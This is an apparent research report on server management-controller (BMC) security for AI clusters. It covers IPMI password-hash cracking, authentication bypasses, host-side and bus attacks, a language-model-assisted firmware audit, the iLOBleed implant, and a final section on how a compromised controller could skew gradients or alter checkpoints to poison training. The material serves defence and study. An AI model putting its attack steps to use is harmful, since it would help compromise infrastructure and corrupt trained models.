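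Criminals have used the network route for years. Moore calls CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in HPE's iLO, the most exploited iLO bug. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.) He also lists the 2018 JungleSec ransomware among attacks that got in through BMCs. The security vendor Secure.com, in *24,000 Data Center Servers Sit Wide Open* (2026), reports that researchers have found ransom notes on some BMCs exposed to the internet.

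### The IPMI login

The best-known flaw is part of the IPMI 2.0 login itself, which works as follows:

1. The caller and the BMC agree on which algorithms to use.
2. The caller sends a username and a random number.
3. The BMC replies with a random number of its own and an HMAC, a short code computed from the details of the session, with the account's password as the key.
4. The caller sends back a code of its own to show that it knows the password too.

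The third step lets an administrator check that the machine answering is the real BMC. But the BMC sends its code before the caller has proved their identity, so an unauthorized caller can stop there and keep the code.

If h is the code, K is the password and m is everything else that goes into the calculation (the session numbers, both random numbers, the server's identifier, the requested role and the username), then h = HMAC(K, m). The stranger knows h and m, so they can test any guess K′ by checking whether HMAC(K′, m) equals h. They do this on their own computer, so no failed logins occur on the BMC that it could log or that could lock the account. The security researcher Dan Farmer published the problem in 2013, and it became CVE-2013-4786.

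How easily an attacker can recover the password from the code depends on the password. HPE prints a different factory password on each server's label, and on many servers it is eight digits. One GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. Moore found 694 working HPE controllers, at 84 organisations, that still used the factory password. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware that HPE released for iLO 4, so updating had not protected them. Most of the 694 were in blades, thin servers that share an enclosure, and their owners had set them up through the enclosure without configuring each iLO.

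Newer HPE models had few such controllers, with one among 4,185 iLO 5s and none among 2,342 iLO 6s, but these low counts may only mean that nobody has searched all the possible passwords. Moore has completely searched only the all-digit ones. Other HPE factory passwords use 34 different letters and digits, which gives about 1.8 trillion possibilities. A long, random password would make this kind of guessing impractical.

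The attacker also needs a valid username. When NVIDIA's offensive security team tested AMI's firmware, it found that the BMC's response times revealed which usernames existed. A recovered password often gives access to more than IPMI, because IPMI, Redfish and the browser console often share one set of accounts (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems*).

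The design has a second weakness, which a strong password does not fix. A careful system stores only a one-way hash of each password, which cannot be turned back into the password. An IPMI BMC needs the actual password to compute its code, so it has to store the password in a recoverable form. Manufacturers encrypt the stored passwords, but the key has to be somewhere on the same board. In Moore's comparison, Lenovo uses a separate key for each board and keeps it in a security chip. OpenBMC keeps the key next to the passwords, so anyone who can read the BMC's files can decrypt every account's password on that machine. Supermicro builds one key into its firmware, and that key decrypts passwords exported from any affected machine.

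In 2013 Farmer also exposed an option that disables authentication, and some BMCs accept a login with an empty username. Owners can block both, and most have. In a 2026 scan of the public internet, Moore completed a session without a password on 697 machines and found 7,614 that accepted an empty username.

AI servers have also had IPMI flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25531* (2023) describes one in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX H100. The BMC protected its credentials poorly and could let an attacker run code. The flaw had a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10 and affected firmware older than version 23.08.18.

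### Skipping the web login

Redfish avoids the IPMI login, but CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, let attackers skip Redfish's own login. A BMC offers Redfish to the management network and, over a link inside the chassis, to its own host. AMI's firmware relied on information supplied by the sender to decide whether a request came from the host, so an outsider could pass as the host.

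AMI's flaw had the highest possible severity rating, 10 out of 10. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, it was published on 11 March 2025, and an attack could be automated and would give the attacker total control. On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Moore, and was added almost 12 years after the US government's first alert about IPMI.

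Little is publicly known about who exploited the flaw. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a June 2025 news article, cites the firmware security company Eclypsium, which named five hacking groups. All five have a history of exploiting firmware or gaining lasting access to valuable targets, which makes them plausible suspects but doesn't show that any of them used the flaw.

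AMI had a patch ready, but the server makers that use its software each had to build the patch into their own firmware. SecurityWeek reported that AMI's BMC software is in millions of devices and that Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. By the time CISA listed the flaw, only some manufacturers had released a fix. The June 2025 article lists NVIDIA and Supermicro among the users of the affected AMI product line, although their machines may not all have had the flaw.

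Cisco had a similar problem in 2026 with its Integrated Management Controller, the BMC in its servers. According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, the controller mishandled password-change requests, so an outsider without an account could set a new password for any user, including an administrator. This flaw, CVE-2026-20093, was rated 9.8, and Cisco disclosed four others with it. Network World's *Cisco fixes critical IMC auth bypass present in many products* (2 April 2026) reports that Cisco had released patches and that the controller is also in many Cisco appliances. Owners of these appliances may not think of them as servers with a BMC.

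An attack through Cisco's flaw would probably leave a trace, because the real administrator's password would stop working. An attacker could avoid this by choosing an account that nobody uses.

In Moore's 2026 scan, 84,765 machines on the public internet responded to Redfish requests, about twice as many as responded to IPMI. He found five flaws in Redfish and other web interfaces of various products. Exploiting four of them requires a login: an administrator's for one, an Operator's for another and any valid login for the other two. The fifth requires no login and gives the attacker full control of the BMC's operating system. Switching from IPMI to Redfish avoids the 2013 defect, but the owner still depends on how well each manufacturer wrote its web server.

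### From the host

An attacker with full rights on the host can often take over the BMC without a password. OpenBMC by default gives administrator rights to messages from the host, so an attacker there can create a BMC account, change an existing password or install firmware. The attacker can then log in over the network with a valid account, and the BMC's records will show an ordinary login.

HPE's iLO has a similar channel. Moore found that a program with full rights on the host can manage the iLO without credentials, because the iLO logs it in automatically based on where the request came from. Lenovo lets the owner choose which rights the host channel has. According to Moore, companies that rent out whole servers disable the channel because a tenant could otherwise reconfigure the BMC.

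Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260), public since January 2019, uses hardware bridges in ASPEED's BMC chips, not the BMC's software. These bridges let the host reach addresses inside the BMC. Moore counts four, including one through the graphics adapter and one meant for debugging. If any of them is open, software with full rights on the host can read and write the running BMC's memory and the part of the chip that controls its flash. The attacker needs no BMC account, opens no session, and sends nothing over the management network, so the usual logs would not record the attack.

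The AST2400 and AST2500 chips left the factory with these bridges open. Firmware can close each one, but Moore says affected machines shipped for years after the flaw became public. In his DEF CON slides, he adds the newer AST2600 to the list and reports that an attacker can later undo some of the protections, and he tested new methods for doing so. HPE's version of the GB200 compute tray uses an AST2600. Moore has not reported a test on that machine, and its firmware may have closed the bridges, so an owner would need to check.

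These flaws let someone who breaks into one host take over its BMC, use the BMC to reach the management network, and attack other servers' BMCs from there. In a rented cluster, a customer with administrator rights on a machine can start this attack without breaking in.

### From another component

The BMC also exchanges data with the other parts of the server, including network cards, power supplies and GPUs, over an internal connection called the platform management bus. It requests information such as each part's name and firmware version, but does not check the identity of the device that replies. Moore writes that being connected to the bus is the only credential this channel requires.

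Each reply the BMC reads includes its own length, or the number of items that follow. Moore found firmware that uses these numbers without checking that the data fits in the memory set aside for it. A reply with a false length could overwrite neighbouring memory, which is a common way to take control of a program. One of the flaws is in how the BMC handles firmware update messages, and it takes effect before the BMC has checked the update's signature.

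An attacker using this route would need to control a part. Moore suggests a counterfeit component, a second-hand riser (a small board that holds expansion cards) or a network card with its own firmware flaw. No break-in of this kind seems to be public, so the threat is inferred from the flaws in the code. The threat matters to a consortium because members may supply parts, and inspecting the BMC on delivery would not reveal a network card used to attack it a year later.

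### An audit by language models

Moore's 2026 audit, *Lights Out*, is the broadest public study of BMC flaws so far. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and decompiled the programs in them, converting machine code back into readable C code. He used language models to find possible flaws in this code, then tried to refute each one. He tested the remaining flaws in an emulator, which imitates the hardware, and some also on physical servers, of which he had nine, from two vendors.

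The project used 38 billion tokens, the units of text that language models process, between 1 July and 2 August. The models wrote 161 million of these, and nearly all the rest were stored context that they reread. Half of the tokens went to measuring how common the flaws were, and 6 percent to developing exploits.

Moore gave the same piece of iLO 4 code to eight models to see how reliable they were. The code had 12 known problems, each checked by hand. All eight models found the same six problems, but two others were each found by only one model. He therefore gave each file to several models and used agreement between them to filter out noise.

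The audit produced 620 leads. Moore set aside 210 that belonged to groups he had already dealt with, such as default passwords and known flaws. His list for closer study had 313, of which 273 were still blocked in mid-July. He made these counts on different dates, so they don't add up to a single total. He confirmed 123 findings, of which nine were critical and 14 high, and drafted 35 advisories to eight vendors. The findings cover 31 vendors, some of which, such as Eaton, make power equipment, so not all 123 are flaws in BMCs.

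Moore recorded 396 unsuccessful experiments. Fuzzing, a standard technique that sends malformed data to devices in the hope of a crash, produced no crashes. The models read the code but found no known flaws in the third-party components that vendors had bundled into their firmware. An outside tool found nine candidate flaws, seven of them of that kind. The audit did rediscover at least one older flaw elsewhere. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026), which runZero published in September, describes a Lenovo flaw that gives an attacker full control of the BMC's operating system and had been public since 2024.

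Most of the findings require a valid login, but Moore also found four ways to get administrator rights without one, in firmware from three vendors. Some of these work because the firmware doesn't correctly track which stages of the IPMI login have succeeded. Each stage should run only if the previous one succeeded, but in the flawed versions a session could become active without the caller ever proving that they knew the password.

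Other flaws affect messages sent after login. The caller and the BMC agree at the start to sign and encrypt their messages, and each message has markers showing whether it is signed and encrypted. Code from three vendors relied on the markers instead of enforcing the agreement, so it accepted unprotected messages. An attacker could then insert commands into an administrator's session. The same mistake in three separate codebases suggests that the specification is easy to misimplement, so buying from several vendors would not necessarily avoid the problem.

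Moore then estimated how many devices an attacker could easily take over without credentials. The internal sample comes from runZero customers' networks.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Takeover possible through flaws known before the audit | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Takeover possible once the new flaws are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
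| Sends the password code to any caller | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

These are exposure estimates from a scanner, and Moore did not take over 28,785 machines. The DEF CON slides give different rates, from 8 to 21 percent on the internet and from 12 to 30 percent internally, because they also count default and weak passwords. Counting more weaknesses should not have lowered the internet figure from 22.9 to 21 percent, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the increase.

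The audit also shows that finding BMC flaws now takes less specialist labour. Moore is an expert with good equipment, and he had to refute most of what the models proposed. But the firmware he studied was mostly easy to obtain and unpack, and an attacker can use the same models and needs only one working flaw in the right product. In a podcast on infrastructure security, Eclypsium warned that AI may help attackers find weaknesses in equipment that defenders barely monitor.

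### The OpenBMC disclosure

For AI clusters, the most important results concern OpenBMC, because NVIDIA's build of it runs on GB200 compute trays. Moore expects OpenBMC to become the dominant firmware and names Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C among the companies building on it. On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. Turning off IPMI over the network should prevent remote attackers from reaching this code.

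In 2021, Google's security researchers found a comparable flaw in OpenBMC that let an attacker get administrator rights during the IPMI login (CVE-2021-39296, rated 10). The project fixed it. According to Moore, this was the only published flaw in how BMCs implement the IPMI protocol between 2013 and his own work. runZero says earlier researchers found many flaws in single vendors' products but rarely went back to the protocol code. That may explain why so many flaws remained.

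It is unclear which vendors have fixed the 2026 flaws. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, described the audit's findings as largely unpatched on 10 August, five weeks before the OpenBMC disclosure. runZero lists eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, AMI's MegaRAC and Dell's iDRAC, and is withholding details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends. runZero advises owners to watch for their vendors' notices.

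It is also unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed its own build of OpenBMC. The flaws that Security NEXT reported in September were in NICo, NVIDIA's fleet management software, so updating NICo does not repair the firmware on the BMCs. Owners can use Moore's open-source scanner, OOBscan, to check whether a BMC has the patch for one of the OpenBMC flaws.

Each company that uses OpenBMC takes a copy, changes it and releases it on its own schedule, so a fix in the main project does not reach servers automatically. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* looked at the versions from IBM, Intel and Supermicro and concluded that it is hard to track which flaws affect which products. The problem is real, though Eclypsium has an interest in this conclusion because it recommends a commercial alternative from AMI.

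IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868*, for example, describes another OpenBMC flaw but covers only IBM's own servers and uses IBM's own version numbers. An administrator with a different brand of server can't tell from it whether their machines are safe. The flaw, rated 6.5, let a read-only user give themselves administrator rights through the web interface. A consortium would naturally give read-only accounts to members who are supposed to watch the BMCs without controlling them.

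### How many are exposed

Lava, a data centre security company, and Moore each scanned the internet in the summer of 2026 for BMCs with the 2013 defect, which send a password hash to anyone who asks. Lava found 24,650, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (July 2026), and Moore found 24,129.

| Scan | Answer IPMI | Send the password code | Share |
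|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, in Plumb | 36,872 | 24,650 | 67% |
| Moore, first count | 40,634 | 24,129 | 59% |
| Moore, second count | 50,945 | 23,288 | 46% |

The scans found similar numbers of vulnerable machines, 23,000 to 25,000, but the total number of machines that answered IPMI varied by more than a third. The share of vulnerable machines therefore depends heavily on how each group compiled its list, so the absolute number is safer to quote.

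Such counts differ partly because security researchers put decoy devices on the internet to attract and study attackers. Moore classified 27,796 (22 percent) of the 126,151 devices in his scan as decoys. He used nine tests, such as whether one address appeared to be two brands of BMC at once or had at least 12 open ports. His scanner did not test the decoys for flaws, but he kept them in the totals.

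The decoys make Moore's internet percentages too low for real devices. If the same share of the 125,430 devices were decoys, an attacker could take over about 29 percent of the real ones without credentials, almost exactly the internal rate. The other differences remain. Without the decoys, about 24 percent of the internet devices send out the password code, compared with 47 percent on internal networks. Moore attributes the lower rates to survivor bias, which presumably means that many of the weakest machines have already been attacked, fixed or taken offline.

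Kerner reports that some of the exposed machines carry a million dollars' worth of GPUs and have a web login with no password. Lava's team got into BMCs within minutes by guessing simple passwords, and found Supermicro and HPE servers among the worst affected.

### Why a 2013 defect persists

The password code is part of the IPMI 2.0 specification, so removing it would break compatibility with existing management tools. Intel and its partners have ruled out further updates to the standard, so they will not fix the IPMI login.

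Patches help with the flaws that are ordinary mistakes in code, but they arrive slowly. According to Exein, which sells security software for embedded devices, the firmware developer typically writes a BMC fix, each server maker adapts it and tests it on its own hardware, and the operator then has to rewrite the BMC's flash on every machine. Exein estimates that this takes months, and sometimes more than a year. The company profits from selling protection for the time in between, but AMI's flaw followed the same pattern, and some manufacturers still hadn't patched it more than three months after publication.

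Installing updates is harder for operators of AI clusters. Updating an NVIDIA system may require stopping the work on its GPUs, and a training run can span thousands of interdependent servers. Operators therefore have a strong reason to wait until the run is over, so a flaw that becomes public at the start of a three-month run could remain unpatched throughout.

Some owners also don't know that their BMCs are exposed. Kerner describes how a BMC that shares the host's network port can lose its settings, for example after a reset, and request a new address from whatever network the cable is plugged into. If that network faces the internet, so does the BMC. In a 2013 census, researchers found about 100,000 exposed BMCs, and around 40 percent of them were vulnerable. The number has fallen since then, but such accidents will keep adding to it.

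### What isolation achieves

Keeping BMCs on a separate network is the usual defense against these attacks, and it works well against outsiders. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, advises that the IPMI port should never be reachable from the internet and belongs on an administrative network closed to outsiders. Of the 694 HPE controllers that still had their factory passwords, only six were on the public internet. To reach any of the other 688, an attacker would first have had to break into its owner's network, which is much harder than scanning the internet.

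Those 688 controllers were still open to anyone already inside the network, and controllers on internal networks are less well secured than those on the internet. Among the BMCs in Moore's internal sample that answer IPMI, 61,817 of 72,996, or about 85 percent, send the password code to anyone who requests it. The sample covers one security company's customers and may not be representative, but it suggests that many owners treat the separate network as a reason not to fix the controllers on it.

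An attacker who gets onto the management network, through a stolen laptop or a compromised head node, can try the flaws that need no login on every BMC connected to it. A captured BMC can then attack its neighbours, so Moore recommends a separate virtual network for each device where the equipment allows it. NVIDIA's reference design puts all of a cluster's management ports on one out-of-band network, so the rules inside that network matter as much as the firewall around it.

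Isolating the management network also does not affect the connection between a host and its own BMC, or the bus that links the BMC to the GPUs and network cards. A consortium member with administrator rights on the hosts could try the host channel or the ASPEED bridges without sending any traffic over the management network.

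## Which firmware implants have been found in real servers?

The only publicly documented implant in the firmware of BMCs in ordinary use is iLOBleed. The Tehran security company Amnpardaz found it on HPE servers in Iran and described it on 28 December 2021. Writers often list other cases with it. In some, the attackers used a BMC but probably did not change its firmware. In others, they altered a different part of the server, though nobody has produced the device in the most famous of these.

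### iLOBleed

Starting in 2020, Amnpardaz, which makes the Padvish antivirus software, investigated several incidents in Iranian organisations in which an intruder had hidden in the iLO, HPE's BMC, to survive a reinstallation of the operating system, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware* quotes the company as saying that, as far as it knew, nobody had reported real-world malware in iLO firmware before.

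The infected controllers were iLO 4s, which HPE built into its Gen8 and Gen9 servers. The intruder added a hostile firmware module that looked like one of HPE's and, according to IT World Canada, changed several of the original modules. This gave the intruder full control over the server.

The most unusual feature was a fake firmware update, which SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* describes. When an administrator tried to install a newer version, the implant blocked the installation without any error. It then displayed the new version's exact number in the web console and elsewhere, along with the normal success messages and log entries. An administrator who followed HPE's security bulletin would therefore have had an infected server that appeared to be up to date.

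The login page revealed the iLOBleed implant. HPE changed that page from blue to black and white in version 2.55, according to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*. The attackers faked the version number but didn't copy the new design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces Amnpardaz's picture of an infected controller that displays version 2.55 on the version 2.30 login page. Amnpardaz warned that the attackers might fix this by copying the new page.

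By the time Amnpardaz's analysts found the implant, the attackers were using it to wipe the servers' disks at intervals, so an owner who reinstalled the operating system would later lose everything again. Amnpardaz thought the attackers wanted to cover their tracks and did not expect anyone to find the implant. The company called the wiping "a blatant mistake", because destroying data draws attention to carefully hidden malware.

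The attackers may have had no further use for the servers. Nobody has published an account of what they did between breaking in and wiping the disks, and the servers may hold little evidence of it. Critical Insight notes that an implant of this kind can alter or erase the iLO's log of its own activity.

### How the attackers got in, and who they were

HPE (2022) linked iLOBleed to CVE-2017-12542, an iLO 4 flaw it had patched in 2017. Amnpardaz was less definite and named two possible routes, the iLO's network port and the server's operating system, where an intruder with administrator rights could reach the iLO. SecurityWeek quotes the company as warning that the second route could infect a server even with the iLO's network cable unplugged. The Record describes both routes as theories, and no later report seems to have settled how the implant got in.

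Nobody has identified the attackers either. Amnpardaz argued that such an expensive implant pointed to an advanced group, which in the security industry usually means a state-backed one. SecurityWeek added that the United States and Israel are suspected of earlier cyberattacks on Iran, but nothing published about the implant itself points to either country.

The argument from cost is also weaker than it looks, because Périgaud and colleagues had already done much of the hard work in public. They studied iLO 4 in late 2016 and early 2017, published their account of its firmware in 2018 and released tools for handling it. An attacker who started in 2019 could have built on this work, so a small, competent team might have been enough.

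Almost everything known about iLOBleed comes from Amnpardaz, which sells security software. Its account is more credible than an account from a single interested source usually would be, because the company published digital fingerprints of the infected and original firmware that others could check a suspect controller against. HPE also acknowledged the report and told customers to update, although it had strong commercial reasons to dispute the finding.

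### Which HPE controllers were at risk

HPE told customers that iLO 5 was unaffected. Eclypsium thought that an iLO 5 could be infected if an attacker could install older firmware on it. Hulshof took a similar view in *DIVD-2021-00039*, written for DIVD, a Dutch group that scans the internet for vulnerable systems and warns their owners. Someone from Amnpardaz also replied to worried administrators in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum.

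| Source | At risk | Newer controllers |
|---|---|---|
| HPE | iLO 4 without the 2017 patch | iLO 5 not affected |
| Eclypsium | iLO 4, possibly earlier models | iLO 5 exposed if it accepts older firmware |
| Hulshof | iLO 4 and earlier | exposed if they accept older firmware |
| Amnpardaz, on HPE's forum | iLO 4, even when fully patched | implant not found, but attacks seen |

The parties disagree largely because HPE was saying which versions contain the flaw, while the others were asking whether a patched controller would stay patched. According to the Amnpardaz poster, an attacker can put an old, vulnerable version back on the controller, infect it and then make the controller look up to date. The French study of iLO 4 supports this, as it found nothing to stop such a downgrade.

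An iLO 5 can block older firmware, but only if its owner turns that setting on. Gen8 and Gen9 servers don't have the setting, and the poster knew of no way to protect them.

The poster also wrote that Amnpardaz had seen attacks affect the firmware of fully patched servers from Gen7 to Gen10. This is the weakest of its claims because it contradicts HPE, and the poster did not say what the attackers had done to the Gen10 machines, on which Amnpardaz had found no implant.

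These controllers are old, but many are still running. In 2026, Moore collected an administrator's password code from 14,579 HPE controllers, and more than half of them (7,816) were iLO 4s. A new AI cluster would not use iLO 4s in its compute trays, though an older storage or management server beside the cluster might well contain one. The implant consists of modules for HPE's own firmware, and NVIDIA's trays run OpenBMC, so someone would have to write a new implant for them.

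### Exposed is not infected

News of iLOBleed prompted several searches of the internet. In one, DIVD found 8,315 addresses with a vulnerable iLO on 1 January 2022 (Janssen, 2022, *Report DIVD-2021-00039*). It warned the owners twice, and by 15 February the number had fallen to 281. An attacker could have infected these controllers, but DIVD did not report finding the implant on any of them.

The fall of almost 97 percent in six weeks suggests that many owners updated their controllers or took them off the internet. But if DIVD judged controllers by the version number they displayed, it could not have distinguished an updated iLO from an infected one with a faked number.

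Eclypsium counted 7,799 HPE controllers on the public internet, of which 5,126 were iLO 4s and 2,322 were iLO 3s. On 44 of them, the login page showed signs of ransomware. An administrator can put a message on that page through the ordinary settings, so a ransom note there probably means a criminal had a login or a working exploit, but it doesn't show that anyone changed the firmware.

### Attacks that needed no implant

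JungleSec, ransomware that criminals spread through BMCs in 2018, is the clearest example of an attack that used the BMC's intended functions, in this case its remote keyboard and power controls. Victims told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers got in through the server's IPMI console, in one case with the factory password still in place. The attackers restarted the server into a maintenance mode that gave them full rights, then encrypted its files with an ordinary encryption program.

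There is therefore good evidence that criminals used BMCs to break into these servers, but JungleSec is not evidence of an implant. Reinstalling the server and changing the BMC's password would probably have removed the intruder. The case matters to cluster owners because it shows that when passwords are weak, an attacker needs little skill and has little reason to modify the firmware.

CISA's 2025 listing of the AMI login flaw, CVE-2024-54085, confirms that somebody used the flaw, but the agency gave no further details, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. The public therefore does not know who the victims were or what the attackers did after logging in, including whether they planted an implant. Eclypsium has warned that attackers could use the flaw to plant code in the firmware.

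The espionage group PLATINUM abused Intel's Active Management Technology, which gives business laptops and desktops remote management similar to a BMC's. According to Eclypsium, the group used it to send commands to infected computers without the traffic passing through the computers' own firewalls. The malware itself ran in the operating system rather than in the controller, so reinstalling the operating system would probably have removed it.

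### The NSA's catalogue

In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published a leaked catalogue of surveillance tools from the US National Security Agency, with entries that mostly date from 2008. Several entries offer implants for named models of server:

- DEITYBOUNCE hid in the BIOS, the host's boot firmware, of Dell PowerEdge servers and ran whenever the operating system loaded.
- IRONCHEF did much the same on an HP ProLiant server and worked with a hidden radio device inside the machine.
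- GODSURGE ran on a small circuit board added to two PowerEdge models, attached to a connector that engineers use to debug the processors.

All three reached the host through its boot firmware or its processors rather than a BMC, although Dell and HP already sold remote management controllers for these machines. The catalogue is strong evidence that a state was building persistent implants for ordinary commercial servers before 2010. It is weaker evidence of how many servers the agency infected, because it is a price list.

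A BMC can now reach some of the places these tools occupied. NVIDIA's security team showed that a BMC can write to the chip that holds the host's boot firmware, so an agency that once needed physical access to plant something there might now be able to do it over the management network. This is an inference from two separate demonstrations, and no public report describes an agency doing it.

### The chips that nobody has produced

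The best-known allegation about BMCs concerns hardware. In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips, not much bigger than a grain of rice, on server boards that subcontractors made for Supermicro. They wrote that the chips were connected to the BMC and could alter the instructions a server ran, and that almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received such boards. The reporters relied on 17 unnamed sources.

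Apple, Amazon and Supermicro immediately denied the story in unusual detail. Within days, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018, Supermicro told its customers that an outside firm had tested current boards and older ones of the kind sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted in the article, said he was uneasy because the attack it described so closely resembled the hypothetical ones he had explained to the reporters.

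Bloomberg stood by the story, and in February 2021 Robertson and Riley published a second one. They reported that US investigators had been examining Supermicro's products for years, that in 2010 the Pentagon had found servers sending data to China because of code hidden in their start-up firmware, and that the FBI had later warned several companies about added chips. Supermicro rejected this account too, and said no US agency had ever contacted it about such an investigation.

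Experienced reporters cited two sets of sources for the allegation, and the denials were categorical. A planted chip would be physical evidence, but since 2018 nobody has published a photograph of one in place or a laboratory report, or produced an affected board. Supermicro's boards are common, and many owners and researchers had good reason to look, though they could have missed a small operation against a few chosen buyers. On the public evidence, the allegation remains unproven, and the broad version, in which dozens of companies were affected, is probably wrong.

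There is better evidence that such a chip could work. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson presented a proof of concept at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. On the Supermicro board he examined, a tiny component sat on the connection through which the BMC reads its firmware from the flash chip, and an implant in its place could change the data as it passed. His implant could turn ones into zeros but not the reverse. Because empty flash memory reads as all ones, the implant could still substitute any data for the blank areas as the BMC read them.

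Hudson got the BMC to run commands that were not in its firmware. His prototype was larger than the part it replaced, and he did not claim that the Bloomberg story was true. The design would evade one of the better checks an owner can make, which is to remove the flash chip and read it, because the manufacturer's firmware would be intact.

An attacker with access to a BMC would seldom need to add hardware, because altered firmware costs nothing to manufacture and leaves no extra part on the board. Binarly (2026) recounts how researchers repeatedly got past the check that Supermicro's controllers make before accepting new firmware. Supermicro issued fixes for two such flaws in 2025, Binarly got around the fixes, and Supermicro released more in January 2026. Binarly's work shows that someone could have installed altered firmware, but it doesn't report a case of this happening.

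### How much so short a list can show

No one has publicly reported a new BMC implant since 2021. iLOBleed is the only resident implant in Moore's August 2026 timeline of BMC attacks, and the only later entry is CISA's listing. No public report describes an implant in OpenBMC or in the controllers of an AI cluster.

Few people can find such an implant, because the usual security tools run on the host and may have little visibility into a compromised controller (InfoQ, 2026). The iLO 4 did not let its owner read the installed firmware, so checking it took a special program. Amnpardaz released one in January 2022. According to Padvish, it copies the firmware and compares the copy with a list of known good versions. Critical Insight reported that the program reads the firmware by exploiting known flaws in the iLO, and advised owners to ask HPE for help instead of running it, because running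 it might void their warranty.

The Slovak company ESET added a scanner for the host's boot firmware to its security products in 2017, and a year later reported LoJax, the first implant in modern boot firmware found on a victim's computer. Kaspersky, which has a similar scanner, reported further implants in 2020 and 2022. Few products scan the flash chip of a BMC, so companies may have found fewer BMC implants partly because they have looked less. Attackers may also have less need for a BMC implant, as the JungleSec case suggests, but nobody has the data to separate the two explanations.

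iLOBleed came to light in unusually favourable conditions. Its operators were destroying data, which gives any owner a reason to call in investigators, and they had left an old login page under a new version number. An intruder who wanted to stay in a training cluster for months would avoid both mistakes.

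## Could a compromised controller change a training run?

Nobody has publicly documented an attacker using a BMC to alter an AI training run. Researchers have shown that a BMC can take over its host and, separately, that small changes to training can plant hidden behaviour in a model. No published experiment combines the two, so the idea that a compromised BMC could change a training run is an inference from these separate results.

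The nearest case in AI involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, confirmed that it had fired someone for allegedly interfering with its model training, according to Fortune (2024). TechNode (2024) reported that the company was suing the former intern, surnamed Tian, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). ByteDance alleges that Tian tampered with code in June and July 2024 because of a grievance over resources, and says this affected a research project but no official ones. Tian did not immediately respond to reporters' questions, according to Insurance Journal (2024). If ByteDance's account is right, ordinary software access was enough to disturb training, and a BMC that controls the host can provide the same access.

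Security Affairs' *Fast16* describes an older case, Windows malware that looked for particular engineering programs and changed their arithmetic in memory so that the results came out slightly wrong. Its makers had to know which programs their victims used. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls Fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored and says it was used against Iran years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Fast16 did not involve BMCs or AI, but it shows that a state has been willing to build malware for this kind of sabotage.

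### How a training run works

A large run repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. Each worker, meaning a machine or group of machines that holds one full copy of the model, loads its share of the next batch of training text.
2. Its GPUs compute a gradient, a list of numbers that says how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors.
3. The workers average their gradients, and every copy of the model applies the same update.
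4. At intervals, the cluster saves a checkpoint, from which the run can restart after a failure.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a synchronous data-parallel training run on several groups of 8,960 chips, spread across more than one data centre.

Training text normally passes through the host's main memory, and checkpoints often do too. Some BMCs can read and write that memory. Weights and gradients mostly stay in the GPUs' own memory, which no published BMC attack has reached. But an attacker who controls the host's software doesn't need direct access to GPU memory to change the run, because that software determines what the GPUs compute.

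### Why one machine can matter

If there are N workers and worker i computes the gradient g_i, every copy of the model applies the average, g = (1/N) Σ g_i. A false gradient from one worker therefore reaches every copy in the same step, divided by N.

With 1,000 workers, an altered gradient of ordinary size makes up 0.1 percent of the average. If the attacker makes it 50 times larger, its share rises to about 5 percent (50 parts out of 1,049). These figures assume that the honest gradients are equally large and point the same way. In practice they partly cancel, so the altered gradient's share could be higher.

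The obvious defence is to check the gradient's norm, or overall size. Measuring each worker's norm before averaging would expose a gradient 50 times too large, but measuring only the average might miss it. If the false gradient is at right angles to the honest average and 5 percent of its size after averaging, it raises the norm by a factor of √(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.1 percent. The check also has to run outside the attacker's control, since a compromised host could report a normal norm and send a different gradient. This is difficult because workers usually exchange running totals, so no other machine may see an individual worker's gradient.

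Training on faulty hardware gives some idea of what an error of this size does. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 cloud machines with silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without any error signal. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. In the worst case, the gradient error was 5.1 percent of the true gradient's norm. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, stayed nearly identical during pretraining, but the weights drifted apart.

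Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on faulty machines, and most did about as well as the model fine-tuned on a healthy machine. On one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on a question-answering test. These errors were accidental. An attacker who could choose the direction of a 5 percent error could presumably change the model more, and the loss curve might still look normal.

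An attacker could avoid the dilution by altering a checkpoint. If the run restarts from it, every worker loads the altered weights at full strength.

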